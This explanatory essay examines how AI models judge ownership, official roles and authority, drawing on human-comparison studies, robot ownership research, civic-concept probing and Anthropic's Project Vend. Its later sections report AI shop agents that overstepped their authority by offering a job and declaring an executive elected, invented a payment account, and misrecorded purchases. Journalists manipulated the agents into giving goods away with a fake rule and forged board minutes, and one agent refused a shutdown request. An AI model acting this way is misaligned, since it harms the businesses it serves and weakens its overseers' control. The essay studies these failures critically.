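The respondents were 108 adults in China and 24 model configurations (models with particular settings), ranging from GPT-4o mini (2024) to 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. Each person judged every scenario once, and each model judged every scenario five times.

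To compare two answers, Xiao and colleagues calculated the share of the points that would have to move to make them identical:

d = ½ Σ |p − q|

Here p and q are the shares the two respondents gave a claimant, and the sum runs over all claimants. If one respondent splits the points 90–10 and another 70–30, d is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The similarity of two respondents is 1 minus their average d across the scenarios.

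Average similarity was 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models. The models therefore resembled one another much more than people did.

Based on the first two figures, models seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, but a model can reach the same average similarity without sharing anyone's view. If half of a large group gave all the points in a dispute to one claimant and half gave them all to the other, two people chosen at random would have an average similarity of 0.5. A model that split the points equally would also have a similarity of 0.5 with every person.

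The models tended to split the points more evenly than people did. Xiao and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one claimant gets everything and 1 when all get the same. It averaged 0.788 for the models and 0.506 for people. With two claimants, these values correspond to splits of about 76–24 and 89–11. The models' answers also varied only about a third as much as people's along the main dimensions on which people differed.

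Newer models' answers were not clearly closer to people's. On a measure that compares the whole spread of answers, where lower is better, GPT-4o mini scored 0.444, but GPT-5 (0.324), GPT-5.6 Sol (0.305) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.329) scored about the same as one another. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had the best score, 0.187. Being trained by a Chinese company does not seem to be enough to explain Qwen's score, because GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the American models. On average, the models' answers were furthest from people's on transfers, the category that includes the music box.

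### When people disagree

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the answers to each scenario clustered around one judgment, formed separate camps or were scattered. People formed camps in 14 of the 42 scenarios. The models did not form camps in any of those 14: they agreed on a single judgment in 11 and gave scattered answers in three. These are some of the contrasts:

| Scenario | Claimant | Points from people | Points from models |
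|---|---|---|---|
| A couple shared a tent that one of them had bought | The buyer | Two camps, around 51 and 100 | Around 70 |
| Someone forged a sword from another person's iron | The maker | Two camps, around 14 and 70 | Around 70 |
| A phone number went to a new user by mistake | The first user | Three camps, around 0, 50 and 100 | Around 25 |
| A wave took a piece of amber before its discoverer could pick it up | The later finder | Around 100 | Two camps, around 40 and 70 |

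For the sword, the models sided with the larger human camp. For the tent, they settled on a compromise between the two camps.

Such camps may reflect different ideas of what ownership is. In *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger (2024) showed American adults simple events in which an object might change owners. Participants agreed about some events and sharply disagreed about others. Their answers suggested at least two intuitive theories of ownership, one based mainly on people's intentions and one based mainly on physical possession. Participants also overestimated how much others would agree with them.

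If people are applying different theories, averaging their answers can produce a judgment that neither theory supports. But it is hard to say that the models were wrong about who owned the tent. The couple's friends might never agree, and the instructions ruled out relying on the law. When people are so divided, there may be no single right answer. A model could still mislead someone by presenting its compromise as what most people think.

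The points are also hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues meant them to show how strong each competing claim is, but a respondent who gives the buyer of the tent 70 points could think that the couple own it jointly or that the buyer is probably the sole owner. Neither interpretation settles whether the buyer may sell the tent without asking. Zhang and colleagues also asked about using, altering and destroying the object, and found that people's views on ownership predicted their answers. Asking models the same questions would show whether they connect ownership to the rights that come with it.

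### What changes people's minds

A model can match people's average judgment and still respond differently to the factors that affect their judgments. In Xiao and colleagues' scenarios about making something from another person's material, both people and models gave the maker fewer points as the material became more valuable. But from a grass rabbit to a gold necklace, the maker's share fell by 43 points among people and 21 among models. The models seem to have given more weight to the creative work, or less to the price of the gold, than people did.

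Models and people differed even more clearly over public recognition. Xiao and colleagues compared scenarios that differed in whether other people regarded a later holder as the owner. When they did, the later holder's share was 16.4 points higher among models but 3.6 points lower among people. In one scenario, someone inherits a remote cottage and keeps the documents. Another person believes it is abandoned, lives there for many years and pays for its upkeep, and the neighbours come to regard them as the owner. People's judgments centred on 89 points for the heir, and the models' on 45.

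Searle thinks institutional facts rest on collective recognition, but he also holds that the general criteria people accept can override their mistakes about particular cases, as with the forged dollars in Albania. The neighbours at the cottage may not know about the heir. If so, people who gave the heir most of the points were following the accepted criteria, while the models' answers implied that a widespread mistake can help create ownership. The models therefore may not apply Searle's theory better than people do.

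The models' answer about the cottage might be legally reasonable, however, because many legal systems can eventually give land to somebody who has occupied it openly for long enough. Xiao and colleagues also point out that their related scenarios differ in several ways at once. The gap of about 20 points between people and models therefore cannot be attributed to recognition alone.

An earlier study, *Social Validation Influences Individuals’ Judgments about Ownership* (Casiraghi, Faigenbaum and colleagues, 2018), isolated the effect of recognition much better, but it tested only people. In the study, 359 adults chose between two claimants in very short stories that varied one detail at a time. In one story, someone discovers a place to live, such as a cave or an island, and someone else later occupies it without knowing about the discovery. Participants favored the discoverer in 18% of judgments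 when nobody had witnessed the discovery and 46% when many people had. In a story about raw material that someone else made into an object, witnesses raised the discoverer's share from 2% to 25%.

Merely telling many people about the discovery made no significant difference. Witnesses also made no difference when the first claimant had built the living space, perhaps because nearly 90% of participants already favoured the builder. But 69% of judgments favoured the discoverer when the occupier knew about the earlier discovery, compared with 24% when the occupier did not.

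So people respond to recognition, at least when it comes from witnesses to how a claim began. In these stories it supported the first claimant, whereas in the cottage story it supported a later one, so the two studies do not conflict. A better test for models would change only what the neighbours in the cottage story believe and why. If the occupier's share rose just as much when the occupier had lied to the neighbours, the models would be confusing ownership with reputation.

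### Household robots

A robot that tidies a home has to work out who owns what before it can respect ownership. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated home with a father, a mother, a son and 34 objects. Their system gave GPT-4o (November 2024 version) each person's role and occupation and a record of who had used each object. GPT-4o then scored how likely each person was to be an owner of each object.

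The system used examples with known owners to set a cut-off for these scores. The aim was for its list of possible owners to include the true owner at least 80% of the time. When it was still uncertain, it asked a question such as whether a cup belonged to the mother or the son. These are the shares of objects for which different methods found exactly the right owner or owners:

| Method | Correct |
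|---|---|
| GPT-4o with only the objects' locations and appearance | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o with the family's details and usage records, but no questions | 57.4% |
| Choose the most recent user | 58.8% |
| Choose the most frequent user | 64.7% |
| The full system, with questions | 98.8% |

Appearance and location were poor guides to ownership, as the bicycle example suggests. More surprisingly, choosing the most frequent user as the owner worked better than GPT-4o did without questions. This rule was right for every object used only by its owner, but for only 11% of objects that several people shared.

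The full system asked about 28 questions for the 34 objects. Without the usage records, it was just as accurate but asked about 32 questions, so most of its success came from being told the answer. People also often learn who owns things by asking, but the answers are not always reliable. For example, if a robot asked Priya who owned the stolen bicycle, she would honestly say that she did.

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes an older system that dealt with what a robot may do once it knows the owner. The system used logical rules and statistical methods rather than a large neural network. It learned its rules from people, who could state a rule directly or say whether it was allowed to do something with a particular object. When the robot, a Baxter, tried to throw away a red object, a man stopped it by saying "No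 Baxter, that's mine!" The robot took this as a claim of ownership, a ban on throwing away that object and a more general rule. It then left the other red objects alone because it predicted that they were his too.

The robot also refused when a second person told it to throw away one of the first man's objects. But when the second person said that the object was his alone, the robot obeyed. It had a rule about owners but couldn't check whether a claim of ownership was true. Tan and colleagues left borrowing, and the rights and duties of owners, to future work. A robot in Tom's garage would need to understand both to fetch Mina's bicycle when Tom wanted to ride it but refuse to help him sell it.

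## Governments, official roles and authority

Mina can sell her bicycle because she owns it, and she keeps that power until she parts with the bicycle. A tax inspector also has powers other people lack, such as demanding to see a company's accounts, but these belong to her office. She loses them when she retires, and her successor gains them.

An office is a status that carries powers and duties and can pass from one holder to the next. Authority is a limited power to make decisions that others have a duty to follow. A government is a set of connected offices whose holders have recognised authority over a whole community, usually everyone in a territory.

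In terms of Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C", an office needs at least two rules. For a mayor, one rule creates the office and determines what its holder can do, and another determines who holds it, for example that whoever wins the most votes counts as the mayor. An office can therefore exist while nobody holds it. The United States had no vice-president for 14 months after President Kennedy's assassination in 1963, because Lyndon Johnson had left the post to become president and the Constitution did not yet provide a way to replace him.

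A government is also different from its buildings. James Madison was still president after British troops burned the White House in 1814. Text can be misleading about this, because journalists write that "the White House" has announced something when they mean the president's staff. The word "government" is ambiguous too. It means the ministers in a report that the Italian government has resigned, but a bank that lends to the Italian government is lending to the state and expects repayment whoever the ministers are.

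### An overreaching official, an exile and a forger

Suppose Nadia is a parking officer in an English town. She leaves a penalty notice on a car parked on double yellow lines, and its owner now owes the council money. The next day, wearing the same uniform and using the same stationery, she leaves a notice declaring that the car belongs to the council. The car's ownership does not change, because no rule gives parking officers that power. Lawyers call such an act *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers".

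Lacking a power is different from misusing one. If Nadia fines a badly parked car because she dislikes the owner, she may be breaking the council's rules, but the owner probably still has to pay unless somebody cancels the fine. To fully test whether a model understands offices, a tester therefore has to ask what an act achieved, as well as what people must and may do.

Recognition is hardest to judge when two governments compete. After Germany and the Soviet Union invaded Poland in 1939, a Polish government operated in exile, first in France and then in London. Britain treated it as the government of Poland, although it controlled no Polish territory. In July 1945, Britain and the United States recognised a different government in Warsaw instead. The ministers in London still claimed the same offices under the same constitution, and a few countries continued to recognise them. Their successors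 maintained the offices until December 1990, when the last president in exile handed the presidential insignia to Lech Wałęsa, Poland's newly elected president.

In 1946, a British court would have said that the Polish ministers in London were not a government, though the ministers themselves would have disagreed. If institutions are patterns of behaviour, as Guala and Hindriks argue, the Warsaw government had the better claim, because it was the one people in Poland had to obey. A test that includes a government in exile needs to specify whose recognition matters.

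A forged order may well name an office that has the power to give it, but nobody who held that office gave it. Forged documents can also be used to claim offices in a company, as in a recent American case. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Corporate Takeover Attempt Based on Fabricated Documents* describes how a man named Berg tried to take control of Tracki, a company that sells GPS trackers. In August 2025, according to Mondaq's *A product of mutual deceit*, he drew up two documents. One removed two directors and made him the only director, and the other dismissed them as officers and appointed him to every office.

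Berg did write these documents, and they would have been effective if he had owned enough of the company. *Section 225 action fails based on fraudulent corporate documents* (2026) explains that the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a Delaware company's directors. But Berg's claim to own shares rested on an earlier document, supposedly from 2019, which the court found was fabricated. Since he could not prove that he was a shareholder, he could not remove the directors and therefore could not appoint himself to any position. An expert had noticed oddities in the 2019 document's font and colours, but the forgery would have been invalid even without them.

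### Looking for civic roles inside a model

*The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, published in April 2026, claims that language models have learned the vocabulary of institutions but do not organise their reasoning around it. The paper attributes this partly to training data. In the Pile, a well-known training dataset, European Parliament proceedings make up less than 1% of the text, and its creators left out the record of US congressional debates because it contained racist material. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Pile also includes a much larger collection of American court opinions, which are full of references to offices and powers.

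According to *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, a model needs four "civic primitives" to interpret an action as part of an institution. The paper illustrates them with a fight at school. A teacher's *role* is her position in the school, and her *responsibility* is what that position obliges her to do, such as documenting the fight. Her *relationship* to the principal determines who can overrule whom, and the school's *purpose* is the reason for these arrangements. The paper predicts that a model without these primitives will mix up the questions of a student, a teacher and a principal, for example by treating the school's discipline policy as optional advice.

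The researchers did not test this prediction directly. They looked for the primitives in the internal activity of three models with published weights: Llama-2-13b-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, both from 2023, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2024. Their method has four steps:

1. They took 100 everyday scenes, such as a child falling over in a park, and put each into two prompts. One began "Pretend you're a civic person", and the other replaced "a civic" with a contrasting description, such as "an independent".
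2. They recorded the model's activity at the end of each prompt, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
3. They calculated the difference within each pair and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, to find a direction that separated the two kinds of prompt.
4. They gave the model 35 new situations without telling it to pretend anything, and measured where its activity fell along that direction.

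On the resulting scale, 0 is the average position of the contrasting prompts and 1 is that of the civic ones. Suppose the "independent" prompts average 2 along the direction and the "civic" prompts average 6. A new situation at 3 would then score (3 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.25, so the model represents it as closer to "independent". Scores can fall below 0 or above 1.

To test each primitive, the researchers replaced "civic" with a more specific word. They also measured honesty, using prompts from an earlier study, to see how a trait that developers deliberately train would score. These are the main results:

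| What the test compared | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role: "communal" and "independent" | −0.047 | 0.008 | −0.039 |
| Purpose: "collaborative" and "independent" | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.334 |
| Responsibility: "obligated" and "independent" | 0.219 | 0.052 | −0.176 |
| Relationship: "accountable" and "independent" | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.801 |
| Role: "communal" and "individual" | 0.082 | 0.291 | 0.376 |
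| Honesty: "honest" and "untruthful" | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.905 |

The paper emphasises the gap in Llama 2 between honesty (0.707) and civic role (−0.047). In Llama 3, honesty rose to 0.905 but civic role hardly changed. The researchers conclude that developers have built honesty into their models but neglected civic structure, which they could strengthen with the same tools.

### What the civic scores measure

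The test of "role" contains no official roles. The paper defines a role as a position within an institution, but the researchers deliberately kept institutional and workplace words out of the scenes. Nobody in them is a judge or a mayor, and the prompts ask only how a "communal" or an "independent" person would respond. A judge is supposed to be independent, and might be a bad judge if she decided cases according to her community's feelings. A score of −0.047 therefore measures a model's default attitude towards a grieving neighbour or a lost wallet, and provides very little evidence about whether the model knows what a judge can do.

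A default also does not imply an inability. Someone who answers "What do you do?" from their own point of view may still know how a town council works. The models evidently represented the difference between a communal and an independent person once a prompt mentioned it, because the direction correctly classified all 20 pairs the researchers had held back for checking. The researchers acknowledge that they measured internal structure rather than behaviour, and that whether the two are connected still needs testing.

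The scores depend heavily on the contrasting word. Llama 2 scored 0.202 when the alternative to "civic" was "independent", but 0.721 when it was "procedural" and 0.746 when it was "detached". Replacing "communal" with a similar word, "embedded", made almost no difference. The score with "independent" may be especially low because asking how an independent person would respond is close to asking for a response with no special instructions. Activity in the plain situations might fall near the "independent" prompts for that reason alone. The plain situations also lacked the opening "Pretend you're", which could have shifted the activity.

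The comparison with honesty has similar problems. The honesty prompts contained true and false statements about the world instead of everyday scenes, and the alternative to honesty was untruthfulness, which is a vice. People want a model to be honest, but they have no comparable reason to want it to be communal rather than independent.

Some civic scores changed between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Responsibility fell, but purpose rose from 0.146 to 0.334, and role rose from 0.082 to 0.376 when the alternative was "individual". The two models also differ in size and training data, so the study cannot show whether the way developers trained them to behave caused any of these changes. The results are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026, because the largest of the three models studied has only 13 billion parameters.

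A better experiment, based on the school example, would ask a model "Can I send Leo home for the rest of the day?" and change only whether a student, a teacher or the principal is asking. If its answers followed the school's rules, the tester could then search the model's internal activity for a feature that varies with the asker's authority, and check whether altering it changed the answers.

### Tests made for governments

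Several tests designed for the needs of public bodies have little to do with official roles or powers. *GovRelBench* (2025) uses a separate model to score how relevant answers from models such as DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen1.5-72B-Instruct are to government affairs in China. A forged decree would also be highly relevant, so the score doesn't show whether a model understands official authority. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for Dutch public bodies, checks their factual accuracy with Dutch translations of general multiple-choice tests. A model could do well on these without knowing that the Crown appoints Dutch mayors.

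That fact would make a good test question, because most writing about mayors in other countries describes elections. A model that relied on this pattern would give wrong answers about how Dutch mayors are chosen and who could remove the mayor of Utrecht.

*AI-Voyager* (2026) comes closer. Its 360 questions are about the contents of bills and other policy documents, mostly American ones. Some require comparing up to four bills, and in 120 of them the system has to find the relevant bills itself. But a rejected bill can contain the same sentences as one that became law. A test of jurisdiction would also need questions about whether a bill is in force, where it applies and which officials can enforce it.

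### A shop with an AI manager

Asking a model about official roles cannot show whether it will respect the limits of a role it is given. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the startup Andon Labs. The shop was a fridge with baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its instructions called it the "owner" of a vending machine, although it could not legally own anything.

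A model that makes a mistake in such a job may lack a concept, such as what it means to owe money. It may have the concept but no way to check the facts. Or it may have both and still give in because its training has made it too compliant. Better records would help a model check the facts, but would not stop it from giving in to a customer it has already identified as lying.

Some of Claudius's mistakes fit none of these descriptions very well. It received payments through Venmo, a payment app, but for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It apparently understood that customers have to pay the seller but got a brute fact wrong, like the model that detected a red traffic light where there was none. It also falsely claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons, and signed a contract there with Andon Labs.

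Willingness to please explains Claudius's discounts better than a failure to grasp what a price is. Customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off even though they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it agreed and said it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Claudius could explain the problem, so it did not lack the concept of a price. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too quick to agree to requests, and also noted that it had trouble learning and remembering.

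### New models and new procedures

A second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a later phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had records of its customers and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering, though a human still had to make the purchases. The shop had far fewer loss-making weeks, but several things had changed at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the newer models alone.

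Anthropic thinks making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. It had to look up a new product's price and delivery date before quoting either. The company describes this as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters". A checklist can similarly stop a tired government official from approving something she knows she should refuse.

Anthropic had less success when it added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, and its higher office changed what it could approve without improving its judgment.

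Both agents also nearly made an illegal contract. An engineer proposed to fix in advance the price of a large quantity of onions in January, and Seymour replied with terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and one side would pay the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price. If the market price were $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe the engineer 400 × $0.15 = $60. If it were $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The Onion Futures Act, an American law of 1958, bans such contracts.

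Very few shopkeepers have heard of this law, so the mistake does not suggest that the agents misunderstood contracts. They seem to have failed to check the plan, and eagerness probably contributed. They could have searched the web for legal problems, but Seymour called the idea "Brilliant!" and moved on to the details. Seymour cancelled the plan as soon as another employee mentioned the law.

When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. Someone pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anybody and that the wage was well below California's legal minimum. Claudius replied that the job would need the chief executive's approval "anyway". It could evidently state a limit on its powers when challenged, but it had not applied that limit when making the offer. Such an offer could matter in law, because a company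 may sometimes be bound by its representative's promise if it gave outsiders good reason to believe that the representative had permission to make it.

The best evidence of a missing concept comes from a vote on what to call the shop's new chief executive. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. Accepting votes it had not counted could be gullibility, but Claudius also treated a vote on a name as an election to an office. Even a fair vote could not have made Mihir chief executive, since nobody had given the shop's customers the power to choose one.

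This could still have been a slip in a long and silly conversation. A tester could check by asking the same model, in a new conversation, whether people who vote on a ship's name also choose its captain by doing so. If it answered no, that would show it can make the distinction but lost track of it in the earlier conversation.

### The forged board meeting

In late 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try to break Claudius. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at first refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". After nearly 70 journalists joined the chat, it bought one for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. Purchases at this stage needed approval from Joanna Stern, the reporter writing the article.

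Two colleagues persuaded Claudius to give away its goods. Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free snacks. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius set every price to zero. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt. Claudius had no obvious way to look up the newspaper's rules, but it could have asked Andon Labs before obeying.

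Anthropic replaced the model with Sonnet 4.5 and brought in Seymour Cash. For a while, the two refused to cut prices. Long then produced a document "proving" that the shop was a Delaware company whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees, along with minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales.

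Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them an attempt to "usurp" its authority. Seymour replied that Long had to get one of four named people to confirm the meeting on the record, and that its own authority stood until somebody proved otherwise. This is a good answer because it separates the document from the decision it was supposed to record and puts the burden of proof on the person claiming the power. But after further discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

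Both agents had identified the forgery, so a missing concept probably does not explain what they did. They did have trouble checking the facts. The four people Seymour named were apparently members of the same newsroom chat, where colleagues had been trying to trick the shop for weeks, so even a confirmation might have been worthless. But that uncertainty was a reason to keep charging for snacks until someone reliable confirmed the meeting. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversation had grown too long for the model to keep track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal that this version had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use. The published messages do not show which of these mattered most, or whether the model was just too agreeable.

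The minutes were also plausible. Counsel Stack's *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* reproduces a 2026 court opinion about three directors who suspended their chief executive in 2025 pending a law firm's investigation. Long's minutes also mentioned an investigation by outside lawyers. An agent that rejected every message of this kind would have ignored a real board too. A shopkeeper doesn't have the trial and expert witnesses that helped the Delaware court rule on Berg's forgery.

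### Shops and stores in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Before a Fortune conference at the start of June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's journalists tested one of these agents, Vendo, whose underlying model their report does not name. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo rejected a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead that presented a request as officially approved. One refusal is encouraging, but it is little evidence that newer agents can withstand weeks of pressure like the Wall Street Journal's. Vendo also lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they were not.

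A member of Fortune's staff also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. Whether the refusal was right depends on whether the staff member had the authority to give that order. A shop assistant should close the shop if the owner tells her to, but not if a customer does. A test of whether an agent understands authority would have to give it the same instruction from someone with authority and someone without, and give it a reliable way to tell them apart.

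Luna, an AI agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs a shop in San Francisco. It hired two people, but their legal employer is Andon Labs. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs also helped with signing the lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits. Luna therefore does much of a manager's work, while Andon Labs has the legal status that makes the contracts and wages binding.

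Luna had also written an attendance policy. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded with warnings and extra training. It had lost track of its own policy, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. It could apply the policy once it had found the text, so requiring it to reread the policy after each late arrival might have prevented the delay.

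Reminders will not always be enough, because an agent can know a limit and still exceed it. Other reports in 2026 of agents exceeding their authority also suggest this. Claudius could say that hiring a guard needed approval, and Seymour could say that the board minutes needed confirmation. For decisions that matter, it is probably safer to have the payment system reject unapproved transactions than to rely on the agent to remember that they need approval.
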